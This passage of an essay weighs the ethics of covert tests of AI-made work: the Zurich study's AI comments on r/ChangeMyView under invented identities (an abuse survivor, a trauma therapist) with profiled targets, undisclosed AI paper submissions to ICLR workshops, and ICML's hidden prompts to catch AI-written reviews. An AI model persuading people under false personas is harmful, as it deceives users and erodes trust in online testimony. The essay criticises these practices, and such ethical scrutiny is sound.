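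The invented identities also damage the measurement. A comment about policing from someone who says he is Black, or about consent from someone who says she is a survivor, has an authority that honest users can't give themselves at will. The success rates therefore reflect both skill at arguing and the advantage of false testimony, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) raises the further doubt that some of the posters may themselves have been bots.

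The researchers report that no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. But users who suspected a bot may well have kept quiet for fear of breaking the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that talking about the fake accounts would not break that rule. Reddit had also removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams.

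The Zurich study's general finding has held up better than the study itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. Unlike the Zurich study, these experiments included human competitors, and they did not require posts from invented survivors on someone else's forum.

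### "They would have said no"

Trott's case for consent begins with the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons, under which people should choose what happens to them in research. A researcher who uses people's judgement without asking treats them as instruments. Even if the data are excellent and nobody suffered identifiable harm, these people have worked for a purpose they never accepted.

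Taken literally, this would condemn much of ordinary life. A novelist who submits a manuscript also uses an editor's judgement for her own ends, but the editor has agreed to read manuscripts and knows what they are for. The posters on r/ChangeMyView had agreed to hear arguments from other people. They had not agreed to help test an AI, and the forum's rules against undisclosed AI gave them reason to think this would not happen.

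The researchers told the moderators that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They may have meant that users respond differently to a comment when they know it comes from AI, which is a real measurement problem. Or they may have meant that the moderators would have refused, as the moderators say they would have. Only the first reason is scientific, and the researchers could have asked the moderators in private without alerting the posters or spoiling the data.

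A reader who commented under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* argued that an expected refusal is never an acceptable reason for not asking. The reader suggested that the researchers could have opened their own forum with looser rules. It would probably have attracted too few people, which to the reader shows how heavily the study depended on a community others had built. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

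Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that an expected refusal isn't always decisive, since employers would refuse to take part in an audit of racial discrimination, and few people think their refusal should settle the matter. But unlike a discriminating employer, a forum user who does not want to argue with a bot has no wrongdoing to hide. For such people, and for nearly everyone who judges a contest or a journal, an expected refusal does seem decisive.

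The researchers' main defenses were that the topic's social importance made the study necessary even though it broke the rules, that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that the risk was low. In Digital Moneybox's *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions*, they call the study "controlled, low-risk" and add that malicious actors could already use the same capabilities on a large scale.

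The question is clearly important, and Trott doesn't deny that. The objection is that the researchers never set out what its importance should be weighed against. Trott also finds it odd to fear that AI will manipulate people online and then assume that using it to do so in a study does little harm. That criticism is a little unfair as it stands, because a good security test also looks like an attack. The Zurich team, however, lacked the permission that security testers get from the company whose systems they attack.

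The manual screening offers limited reassurance. The study's preregistration, which Trott quotes, commits the researchers to reviewing each comment "before or shortly after its publication", so a harmful comment could have been public before anyone reviewed it. The comment about childhood abuse was still visible when the moderators went public. Either the reviewers missed it or they judged it acceptable, which would be more worrying.

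### The waiver conditions

The American waiver rules are the clearest available list of what a researcher should have to show, though they do not bind a Swiss university. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, applied similar tests to the Zurich study in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025).

Defenders can argue that the risk is minimal because liars, trolls and bots are already part of daily life on Reddit, so one more false persona adds little. The argument is stronger for a prize juror, whose job is to read stories. But Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist alone would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Another problem with the comparison to daily life is that the more deception a platform already has, the more a researcher could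 add and still call the risk minimal.

So whether a test meets the condition depends on what the tester submits. A short story under a pen name can pass, but personal testimony to a stranger from an invented rape survivor should not.

A tester can nearly always meet the condition that the research be **impracticable without the waiver** by phrasing the question narrowly. For example, only a covert test can show how often unsuspecting members of r/ChangeMyView give deltas to AI comments. But other designs can test whether AI can out-argue people, including OpenAI's test on archived posts from the same forum. A board should therefore assess the value of answering the narrow question, which Hurst lists as a separate test.

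The Zurich researchers had some grounds for criticising artificial experiments, because the setting does matter. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One chatbot argued against a participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

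But the same result counts against their choice of venue. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have invited others to argue with them, so they are more like the participants in the open conversation than like a public that bots target without warning. Kalla also studied hidden persuasion by using a purpose-built chatbot on participants in an experiment, rather than on strangers in a forum that bans bots.

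**Identifiable private information.** The Zurich team's profiling model guessed people's ethnicity and politics from a hundred scattered comments. The team could say that it used no private information because the comments were public, but the people had never published what the model inferred. The generic condition also did about as well without a profile. Testing a prize requires only the judges' votes, but a panel of three named novelists cannot be anonymous.

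**No harm to rights or welfare.** This condition must refer to rights other than a right never to be studied without consent, because no waiver could satisfy it if that right counted. Defenders will say that the Zurich posters lost none of these other rights, since they asked for counterarguments and got them. The researchers also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

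The opposing argument rests on the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, which gave every poster an assurance that the researchers then broke. Secretly entering AI work in a contest that bans it likewise breaks a promise that judges and rival entrants relied on. The tester has a much better case if the contest has no rule about AI, because there is no such promise to break.

**Information afterwards.** Hurst wants participants debriefed as soon as possible. A tester can easily reach three jurors or thirty examiners, but on the forum the debriefing went poorly. The researchers notified the moderators, who waited for the university's answer before telling users. Someone who had argued with a bot in November therefore learned of it in late April, if at all. By then, more than half of the posts were gone. The people who wrote them had argued with a bot for a study that discarded their data, and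 they were also the hardest to reach.

Hurst, a bioethicist, adds a requirement that the American list lacks, the consent of whoever has authority over the community. A researcher who wants to study a school asks the administration first, and Hurst thinks the moderators should have been asked too. On an ethics committee, Hurst would have required their authorisation and a debriefing with a chance to opt out. But Hurst admits to judging with hindsight and might not have foreseen the invented trauma therapist.

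The Zurich study fails the conditions on risk and rights, and it is doubtful whether it meets the others. A secret entry in a story prize with no rule on AI could plausibly meet all five. The waiver rules therefore don't support the blanket ban on secrecy that the firmest opponents want.

### Wider communities and public opinion

Some critics think the waiver conditions leave out too much because they protect only the people a researcher studies. Rose McDermott, a professor of international relations at Brown University, and Peter Hatemi, a political scientist at Pennsylvania State University, make this argument in *Ethics in field experimentation* (2020). They write that the standard principles grew out of experiments in controlled settings, whereas social scientists now run interventions among the public and can harm people outside the group they meant to affect. They propose an additional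 principle, which a summary in Brown University's *Ethics in Field Experimentation* (2020) calls "respect for wider communities".

*Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (Brown University, 2020) gives examples much more drastic than anything in a writing contest. Turnout studies have altered election results, experiments with social media feeds have manipulated the emotions of hundreds of thousands of people, and studies of financial aid have left some participants homeless. McDermott, the professor, asks journals, universities and professional associations to set enforceable standards for large field experiments, but does not want to end such experiments. Straub and Burton (2025) write in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* that of the new guidelines proposed for social media experiments, "none have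 stuck". They would give platforms and users a say in the rules.

The argument fits the Zurich case well. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen, and much of the anger was about the effect on the forum as a whole. Even a member who never encountered one of the bots now has reason to wonder whether the next commenter is a bot. The argument applies less obviously to a single entry in a large contest, where the person most directly harmed, apart from those running the contest, is the rival who loses a place.

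The political scientist Scott Desposato asked 3,000 American adults and nearly 1,600 political scientists what they thought of studying people without their consent, in a survey he ran in 2015 and published in 2018. They read descriptions of imaginary experiments and rated how acceptable each one was, from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, researchers sent flyers to voters and then observed what the voters did. With consent, scholars rated it 5.33 on average and the public rated it 5.27. Without consent, the scholars' average fell to 3.48 and the public's to 4.47. In the other experiment, which resembled an audit, a researcher posed as a private citizen and asked for information. Removing consent lowered its rating by 1.82 points among scholars and 0.72 among the public. Scholars, who run such studies, therefore disapproved of secrecy more strongly than the public, who might be studied.

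A researcher who assumes that the subjects would have agreed will be wrong about many of them. The public's answers give defenders of secrecy some support, since 55% found the flyer study at least somewhat acceptable even without consent, and 29% found it unacceptable. But Desposato also asked members of the public whether they would rather not have been in the study themselves. When the imagined subjects of the audit were businesses, 18% would rather not have been included if the researcher had asked for consent, and 28% if the researcher had not. For people selling their homes, the figures were 20% and 41%.

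Studies of discrimination were rated about 0.3 points higher than studies of a blander topic such as customer service, and a test of whether judges like AI poems is probably closer to the blander kind. Debriefing made no measurable difference to either group's ratings, even when subjects could have their data deleted. Telling people afterwards may still be right, but respondents did not treat it as a substitute for asking for consent first.

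The survey is limited because it predates the current debate about AI, all the experiments were hypothetical, and only about 11% of the scholars who received an invitation completed the main questions.

### A poem sent to a magazine

Suppose a researcher has a model write a poem and sends it, unsigned, to a small magazine whose guidelines do not mention AI. The editor reads it for two minutes and accepts or rejects it. Reacting to this as people did to the Zurich experiment would be strange. The differences between the two cases show which parts of the objection matter most.

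One difference is that the Zurich researchers were deliberately trying to change the beliefs of the people they studied, and counted it a success when they did, whereas the poem's author wants only an opinion of the poem. The editor also invites work from strangers, expects to reject most of it and has no special reason to believe that an unsigned poem is autobiography. Nobody has read the editor's old messages to work out the editor's politics, or told the editor a false story about abuse.

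The objection from consent still applies, in a weak form. The editor agreed to choose poems for a magazine, not to take part in a study. But few people are so strict in practice that they would object however small the imposition. In Desposato's survey, people approved less of studies that took more of the subjects' time, which suggests that they weigh the burden as well as the principle. Even Trott, who thinks the Zurich study was wrong, allows that deception in research can sometimes be justified. A decent reason and an honest letter afterwards seem enough to justify taking two minutes of an editor's time.

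Small changes to the test would make it harder to justify. If the researcher sends the poem to 300 magazines, two minutes of reading at each becomes ten hours of other people's work, much of it probably unpaid. If the published results name the editors who were fooled, the test can damage their reputations. If an editor accepts the poem and the researcher lets the magazine publish it, a human poet loses that space. If the guidelines exclude AI work, the researcher already knows the editor would refuse and has decided to ignore that, as the Zurich team did with the moderators.

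## The case for asking the organisers and keeping judges blind

People who take a middle position on covert entry tests want every tester to ask the organiser first. The organiser approves the test and warns the judges that some entries are AI-made, without saying which, and the tester withdraws the AI work once the judges have decided. The Zurich researchers, for example, could have written to the moderators before the experiment without alerting any posters. In the Ruth Ganley case, the foundation would know about the story from the start, and its readers and novelists would know that AI had written a few of the 900 entries. The tester would withdraw the story before the prize was awarded.

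A warning makes judges more suspicious, but it can make them more suspicious of every entry. If *B* is again the average score from unsuspecting judges, *s* the share of readings in which a judge suspects AI and *L* the effect of suspicion, the gap that the tester observes between AI and human entries is

*B*(AI) − *B*(human) + (*s*(AI) − *s*(human)) × *L*.

If the warning makes judges equally suspicious of both kinds of entry, the last term is zero and the gap is correct. In an invented example where suspicion lowers an entry's score by 12 points, and judges suspect 30% of the AI entries but only 20% of the human ones, the gap moves by 1.2 points against the AI. This assumes that suspicion lowers the scores of both kinds of entry by the same amount. It also applies only to comparisons within the venue, because a pass rate against a fixed mark still falls if a warning makes judges harsher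 on everyone.

### The AI Scientist at ICLR

The best-documented test of this kind took place in early 2025 at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The entrant was The AI Scientist, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers. It chains several language models to propose an idea, check it against the literature, write and run experiment code, and write up the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the test in full.

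The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), collects studies in which deep learning failed to work as hoped. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in an earlier technical report on the same test, explain how the team arrived at its entries:

1. They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about twenty ideas. They then asked for ideas about real-world uses, such as farming and public health, and got about twenty more.
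2. They picked three of the forty.
3. They ran the whole system several times on each idea, which gave several finished papers per idea.
4. They read the papers and submitted the best one for each idea.

No human edited the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They say they wanted to know whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it would. Lu and colleagues add that without the filtering, the same papers would still have existed, along with others, at a higher total cost. They are right, but reviewers would also have had to read the additional papers.

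It is less clear what the team selected for. Lu and colleagues list fit with the workshop's topic, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues mention coherence and scientific quality. In Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the company describes the entries as the top three for quality and diversity. Choosing the best science is a much bigger human contribution than checking that the code runs. (The accounts also name different models. Yamada and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the code writer, while Lu and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released only after the reviews were in.)

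The team got permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the ethics board of its partner, the University of British Columbia. Sakana and the organisers agreed on three entries to avoid overburdening reviewers. The workshop had 43 submissions in all.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The successful paper tested a training method meant to help neural networks recombine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the method did not help. One reviewer who recommended acceptance chose a confidence rating meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. When the team checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data,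 which could make the results unreliable.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three accepted there. The team judged none of its papers good enough for the main conference.

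The team and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviewers decided. Lu and colleagues say they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had standards for disclosing and evaluating it.

The withdrawal left the measurement incomplete. At this workshop the organisers make the final decision after reading the reviews, and they skipped that step for the AI paper, so they never formally accepted it. Yamada and colleagues write that it would have been accepted if a human had written it. Lu and colleagues report the organisers' view that acceptance was very likely. Sakana's wording is the most accurate of the three, because the company concedes in its post that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper.

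The middle position has a weakness at small venues, where the organisers are often judges too. Asking their permission tells some of the judges which work is the AI's. The obvious fix is to tell one person who has no vote, such as a chair of the wider conference, and let the workshop's organisers record their decision before they learn which papers to withdraw.

### What the reviewers knew

The published accounts disagree about how much the reviewers knew and whether they agreed to take part. The most useful evidence is ICBINB's *Reviewer guidelines* (2025), in which the workshop told reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, as part of "a small experiment". Anyone who preferred not to review such papers could email the organisers by 11 February to have them reassigned. Reviews were due on 28 February.

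| Account | What reviewers knew beforehand | Could they decline? | Whose permission or approval it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | 3 of 43 papers were AI-made | Yes, by email | ICLR's workshop chairs |
| Sakana AI | 3 of 43 papers were AI-made, possibly including their own | Not mentioned | ICLR's leadership, the organisers, an ethics board |
| Yamada and colleagues | Some papers might be AI-made; in another passage, nothing until after the reviews | Yes | ICLR's leadership, the organisers, an ethics board |
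| Lu and colleagues | Some papers were AI-made | Yes | ICLR's leadership, the organisers, an ethics board |
| Scientific American | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The conference organisers |

Yamada and colleagues write twice in their technical report that reviewers knew in advance and could opt out, but they also write that reviewers were "informed of the experiment only after peer review". The workshop's notice shows that the latter statement can't be right as written. Perhaps they meant that reviewers learned the details afterwards, since the notice does not name Sakana or mention the planned withdrawal.

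TechCrunch wrongly reported in March 2025 that Sakana had obtained the reviewers' consent. Lu and colleagues use the word "consent" only for the organisers. Reviewers could opt out, but the workshop treated silence as agreement, so a reviewer who missed the notice in the instructions took part anyway. None of the accounts gives the number who opted out.

The notice also called it "possible, though unlikely" that a given reviewer would get an AI paper. If the organisers assigned papers at random, the chance was 7% for a reviewer with one paper and about 20% for a reviewer with three. "Unlikely" is fair, but some reviewers might have wanted to know the 20% figure before deciding whether to opt out. A reviewer who opted out after seeing their assigned papers, and then lost one of them, could guess that it was the AI's.

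Still, this was far more than the posters on r/ChangeMyView got. The reviewers knew that an experiment was under way and how many AI papers there were, and they had a simple way to avoid those papers.

### Two companies that did not ask

Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also got AI-generated papers into ICLR workshops that year. Neither had told the conference, as an ICLR spokesperson confirmed, according to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*. Reviewers did not know that Autoscience's system, Carl, was an AI, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), and they accepted three of its four papers, which had varying amounts of human input. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) places the acceptances in the Tiny Papers track, which takes very short papers.

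Sakana criticised a rival's Tiny Papers entries in a footnote to its own announcement. It did not name the rival, but the description fits Carl. Sakana said that people had written the related-work section, polished the language and fixed the citations. It also said that reviewers had on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, had accepted the papers. Sakana wanted to be recognised as first, so it had a motive to belittle the competition, though it attributes these details to the rival's own report and published reviews.

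The academics TechCrunch quoted objected mainly that nobody had agreed to evaluate a company's product for free. A workshop co-chair quoted by Idle Words (2025), a researcher's blog, makes a related complaint about careless submissions in general, that "you can't just submit any random 5 page document" and expect people to spend time reviewing it. Organisers who know about a test can limit its size, as ICBINB's did, or refuse it. Ashwinee Panda, who was organising a different ICLR workshop, said that Sakana had asked to run its experiment there and that the organisers had turned it down.

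Autoscience responded to the problem only after the workshops had accepted Carl's papers, when it had little to lose by withdrawing them. According to The Digital Insider's *Autoscience Carl*, it withdrew the papers to avoid controversy and planned to propose a separate workshop for AI-made research at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Sakana, by contrast, had promised to withdraw before the scores were known to it, and the organisers could hold it to that promise.

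Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's co-founder, told Undark that the company was building systems to hold Carl's experiments to the standards a university would apply. One standard already built into Carl is that it does not use human subjects. But the company's own test of Carl relied on the judgement of reviewers who did not know they were evaluating an AI system. The ethics board's protocol treated Sakana's reviewers as human participants. If that was right, it is hard to see why Autoscience's reviewers were not participants too.

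Intology then moved to a bigger venue, announcing in *Zochi publishes a paper* that its system, Zochi, had a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, the leading conference on language processing. Scientific American notes that humans checked the results before submission and handled the communication with reviewers. Communicating with reviewers makes secrecy harder to defend. The ICBINB reviewers only wrote reviews, but at many conferences and journals the authors answer criticisms and the reviewers reply. A tester who keeps the secret there has to converse with the judges while hiding what they most need to know, that the author is an AI.

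Permission also resolves a conflict with authorship rules. Under ICBINB's guidelines, adapted from ICLR's, language models are not eligible for authorship. The organisers could make an exception for an experiment they had approved. A tester who doesn't ask must either break such a rule or credit people with work they did not do.

Asking for permission takes time, the organisers may refuse, and a competitor who doesn't ask can announce first. Autoscience announced Carl's acceptances on 3 March 2025, ahead of Sakana. R&D World (2025) added a note about Carl to its article on Sakana's paper after learning of Autoscience's earlier claim. As long as the press rewards whoever is first, companies have a reason not to ask. Conferences could remove much of that reason by announcing that they will disown any result obtained without permission.

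### Organisers who keep the secret themselves

An organiser can approve an AI entry without telling the judges. In the Jiangsu science fiction contest, Fu Changyi invited the AI story and hid its origin from the judges. This approval did little to protect them, because the person who gave it also wanted to see what would happen. Approval protects judges better when it comes from someone who would be content to refuse.

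Sometimes organisers have a good scientific reason for keeping the secret. In an experiment that Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues reported in 2010, two orthopaedic journals sent 238 reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript. The methods were identical, but one version reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between the treatments. Of the 210 reviewers who responded, 97% of those with the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those with the other. The versions did not otherwise differ in substance, so the reviewers were favouring the positive result.

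No outsider could have run this experiment, because someone who submits a manuscript to a journal gets two or three reviews and cannot choose who writes them. The editors could assign the versions at random to a couple of hundred people and make sure the fake was never printed. Apart from ethics, this is a strong reason to ask organisers. With their help, a tester could send one AI paper and a comparable human paper to dozens of reviewers each, and measure the gap instead of inferring it from a single acceptance. The ICBINB test made little use of this advantage, since only three reviewers read the successful paper. Using more reviewers would take up more people's time, and Emerson's 210 reviews were already a lot of work on a fake paper that would not be published.

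Organisers can also test their own judges. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) secretly checked whether reviewers were using AI where the rules forbade it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the check caught hundreds of reviewers. The organisers rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, for policy violations. Nihar Shah, the computer scientist who led the effort, said he had hardly seen such strong support for anything in his years of work on peer review, because people were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot.

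When NeurIPS ran a similar check that year, some reviewers were angry. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Auer had at first rejected one paper after mistaking the organisers' check for cheating by its authors, and reversed the decision after finding the same thing in another paper. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thought the check blamed reviewers for wider problems with peer review. Auer's mistake is more worrying than either objection, because it nearly cost innocent authors a fair review. A secret test run by organisers can harm people it neither tests nor helps, just as one run by an outsider can.

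In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, more considerately. With the cooperation of the game's publisher, AlphaStar played ranked matches on the public European servers against players who had opted in through the game's menu. It used anonymous accounts, so these players did not know which opponent it was. It reached the top league and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

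The players here were competitors, not judges, but the same division of knowledge would work for judges. The main difference from ICBINB is that players took part only if they opted in. This makes the sample self-selected, and people who volunteer to face an AI may be more curious about it than other players, or more inclined to try odd tactics against it. A tester can check for some of this by comparing the volunteers' records with everyone else's.

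### Whether an organiser can consent for unpaid judges

Reviewers and prize readers, who are often unpaid, agree to let an organiser decide which entries they read, by what criteria and by when. It doesn't obviously follow that the organiser may also enrol them in a study.

In an essay on social experiments that researchers run with a partner, Humphreys separates two kinds of proxy consent. In the delegated kind, people choose someone they trust, who hears all about the experiment and decides for them. In the weaker, "authoritative" kind, researchers ask someone who already speaks for a group in other matters, such as a community leader, and assume that this authority extends to research. An organiser's approval is of the weaker kind, since no ICBINB reviewer had appointed the organisers to make decisions about experiments. Humphreys notes that American guidance tends to call a proxy's agreement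 "permission" to avoid confusing it with consent, and that is the right word for what Sakana got from ICLR.

A tester might argue that the organiser, not the tester, is responsible for what happens to the judges. Humphreys calls this the "spheres of ethics" argument. On this view, a partner such as a government or charity carries out the intervention and is responsible for it under the standards of its own field, while the researchers are responsible only for the research. The argument is most convincing if the partner would have done the same thing without the researchers. For example, a police force that is already changing its patrols doesn't need a criminologist's ethics board to approve the change.

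By that test, Sakana can't pass its responsibility to the workshop, because ICBINB would have held its peer review anyway but would not have given reviewers those three papers. Shen Yang has a somewhat better claim in the Jiangsu case, since Fu proposed the entry and decided to keep it from the judges. Humphreys' two warnings still apply, though. The partner may not be independent of the researcher, and its standards may be too low to rely on. Humphreys also describes an abuse of the argument, in which a researcher advises on an intervention as a consultant and later analyses the data as a scholar. A company that sponsors a prize, suggests an AI entry and then publishes the result would be doing much the same.

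Judges sometimes have no right to refuse. In Humphreys' example of police patrols, possible criminals get no say in where officers go, though they might still object to being used as data. ICML's check is similar, because a reviewer who accepts a rule against using AI can hardly claim a right to break it unobserved. This reasoning doesn't excuse an organiser who secretly tests a prize juror.

A fully covert test takes away three kinds of control that Humphreys distinguishes: control over whether to take part, how to act once involved, and what others make of the results. Asking judges for consent afterwards, which Humphreys calls deferred consent, can restore only the last. At ICBINB, reviewers could leave, and those who stayed knew enough to read with AI in mind. Afterwards the team asked the successful paper's three reviewers for permission to print their reviews. Two agreed and one did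 not reply, so the team printed two. It only partly respected the missing permission, because it still published the third reviewer's score and included that reviewer in its summary of what "all reviewers" thought.

Humphreys also suggests that researchers and partners sign a memorandum at the start, and that researchers show partners mock tables of results so the partners understand what the study could find. For an entry test, a mock headline might be even more useful. If organisers saw "AI paper passes peer review at top conference" above their workshop's name before the test, they would know how their reviewers' decisions could be publicised.

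The best way to avoid proxy consent may be what Humphreys calls superset consent. The researcher describes several possible experiments and asks which of them a person would accept, without saying which one will happen. A venue could do this when judges sign up, by asking whether they would read human work, AI work or either without knowing which, and whether researchers may use their scores. Judges who accept either have consented for themselves and remain blind. StarCraft's menu option worked roughly this way. ICBINB came close, and could have obtained this consent by asking reviewers to tick a box to take part instead of asking objectors to send an email. If half the reviewers left the box empty, the organisers would also learn that they had been about to consent for many people who did not want to take part.

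## The case for open tests with consenting judges

A researcher who recruits willing judges doesn't need an organiser to consent on their behalf. Advocates of open testing think researchers should normally test AI work this way, because an open design can usually answer the question a secret entry is meant to answer. Their best precedent is a hiring study in which three economists had employers rate applicants they knew were invented, and gave them a reason to take the ratings seriously.

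### Rating invented applicants for a real reward

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, worked with employers who recruit final-year students at the University of Pennsylvania:

1. The university's careers office emailed employers who had recruited its students before and offered them a new tool for finding candidates. The email mentioned that researchers would use the anonymised responses.
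2. The researchers took parts from more than 700 real student résumés and recombined them into invented ones. Chance set the grade average, degree subject, summer jobs and skills, as well as a name that suggested the applicant's sex and race.
3. Each employer rated 40 of these résumés on two ten-point scales. One was for how much they would like to hire the person, assuming the person would accept. The other was for how likely the person was to accept.
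4. The researchers used the ratings to estimate what each employer valued, and sent the employer the résumés of ten real students who fitted.

Those ten résumés were the employers' only reward for about half an hour's work. Careless ratings would get them worse candidates, so they had a good reason to answer honestly.

The 72 employers gave 2,880 ratings. An extra point of grade average, such as 4.0 instead of 3.0, raised their interest ratings by about 2.2 points. A prestigious internship added 0.9 points. An ordinary internship in an earlier summer added about half a point, but a summer job as a barista or cashier made no measurable difference. Employers did not discriminate by race or sex on average, but those hiring for science, engineering and mathematics rated white women and nonwhite men about half a point below white men.

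Employers also thought white women were less likely to accept a job. An ordinary audit can't separate that belief from a lack of interest in the candidate, because either could stop an employer from calling. The ten-point scale also helps answer Neumark's objection that an audit's result depends on the employer's threshold for calling. Kessler and colleagues could set the threshold at any rating and calculate what an audit would have found. Most effects kept the same direction at every threshold. The preference for students from Wharton, the university's business school, disappeared among the highest-rated résumés, so an audit of very selective employers would probably have missed it.

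Low told Knowledge at Wharton, "We didn't have to trick employers into doing this." That is true of the résumés but less so of the study's purpose. The researchers matched the racial mix of the names to the US population partly so that employers would not guess that race was being studied.

Low also objects that audits waste time, citing 90 published studies with perhaps 2,000 résumés each and 30 seconds of reading per résumé. That comes to 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year, spread over a decade and thousands of employers. The paper's better objection is that employers who learn to distrust fake résumés may also reject real applicants who resemble them.

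The method failed when the researchers tried it again at the University of Pittsburgh, where the effect of grades shrank to about a tenth of its earlier size. Many Pittsburgh employers wanted a particular degree, such as civil engineering, and gave a third of the résumés the lowest possible rating. Among résumés with a suitable degree, the effect of grades was much larger.

### A version for magazine editors

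Researchers could adapt this method to fiction. Wharton's *IRR Researcher Site* divides a study into collecting real résumés, building the survey and finding employers who want candidates. For fiction, they would collect unpublished stories from writers looking for a magazine, and recruit editors looking for stories. They would then give each editor 16 other stories without labels, eight by people and eight by a language model, and tell the editor that the set included both. The editor would rate each story from 1 to 10 and mark the ones worth printing. In return, the editor would get first refusal on ten of the collected manuscripts, chosen to suit the taste shown in the ratings.

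If the researchers use every rating to learn an editor's taste, an honest rating leads to better offers even when the story is AI-made. Offering editors the human stories they had just rated highly might seem simpler, but an editor who suspected that a story was AI-made would then gain nothing by rating it carefully.

Editors may still mark down stories they suspect. Kessler and colleagues had a similar problem with employers who doubted that a strong candidate would accept a job offer, so they told employers to assume the candidate would. Researchers could likewise ask editors to rate each story as if a person had written it, and to record their suspicions separately after rating the whole pile. Some editors won't manage to ignore their suspicions, but the researchers can check whether an editor gave unusually low ratings to the stories they suspected.

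Matching is harder than it was for résumés, because a grade average is a number, while a taste for dry humour or unreliable narrators is difficult to infer from 16 ratings. If editors expect poor matches, they have little reason to put effort into their ratings. The Pittsburgh failure points to another risk. If researchers send realist family stories to editors of science fiction magazines, the editors will give nearly everything a 1, the gap between human and AI stories will shrink towards zero, and a company could announce that its model writes as well as people do.

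With 30 editors, the study would yield 480 ratings. If these varied as much as the employers' ratings did, and each editor read different stories, the margin of error on the gap would be about half a point either way. By contrast, if magazines accept 2% of submissions, a tester who secretly sent one AI story to each of 30 magazines should expect less than one acceptance and would learn almost nothing. The open study takes more of each editor's time, around 80 minutes at five minutes a story, but the editors have agreed to this and get something back.

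### Letters from real constituents

Researchers who need to observe ordinary behaviour can't always tell people about a study beforehand, but they can deceive them less. In *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents*, Bischof, Cohen and colleagues (2021) distinguish deception about who is writing, about whether research is going on, about its purpose, and about facts. They think audits of politicians can rarely avoid hiding the research and its purpose, but should not use invented senders or false information.

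Landgrave openly invited legislators to take a research survey in return for a donation to a college scholarship fund, and hid only the study's purpose. Landgrave randomly assigned whether the fund was for Hispanic students or for students in general, and whether the donation would carry the legislator's name. Bischof and colleagues object that politicians probably treat a researcher's request differently from a constituent's letter.

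A study of British MPs used real constituents to test whether MPs respond differently to people who hold different views on the same issue. Student recruiters found volunteers, who approved a standard letter that matched their opinion and let the researchers open an email account in their name. The recruiters earned £2 for each completed survey whether or not the person agreed to write, which reduced the pressure on friends and relatives. The 291 volunteers sent 624 emails to 102 MPs and received the replies.

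The MPs still didn't know about the study, and most of these emails would not have existed without it. The opinions were genuine, but the researchers supplied the wording and chose the timing. Each MP got about six emails on average over a month, a light burden for an office that receives roughly 100 items a day, though some MPs got two and others ten.

Kreps and Kriner's test of machine-written letters to American legislators could have worked this way. Each volunteer would write a letter, have a model draft another from the same notes, approve both, and send one chosen at random. Using real senders might improve the measurement, because many MPs' offices answer properly only after checking that the writer lives in the constituency. The design would not reproduce the attack that worried Kreps and Kriner, in which thousands of letters come from people who do not exist.

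It doesn't transfer well to a story prize either, because a constituent can honestly sign a letter that software drafted, much as people sign a campaign group's letter, but a writer who signs a model's story misleads the jury about who did the writing that the prize rewards.

### Old arguments and new raters

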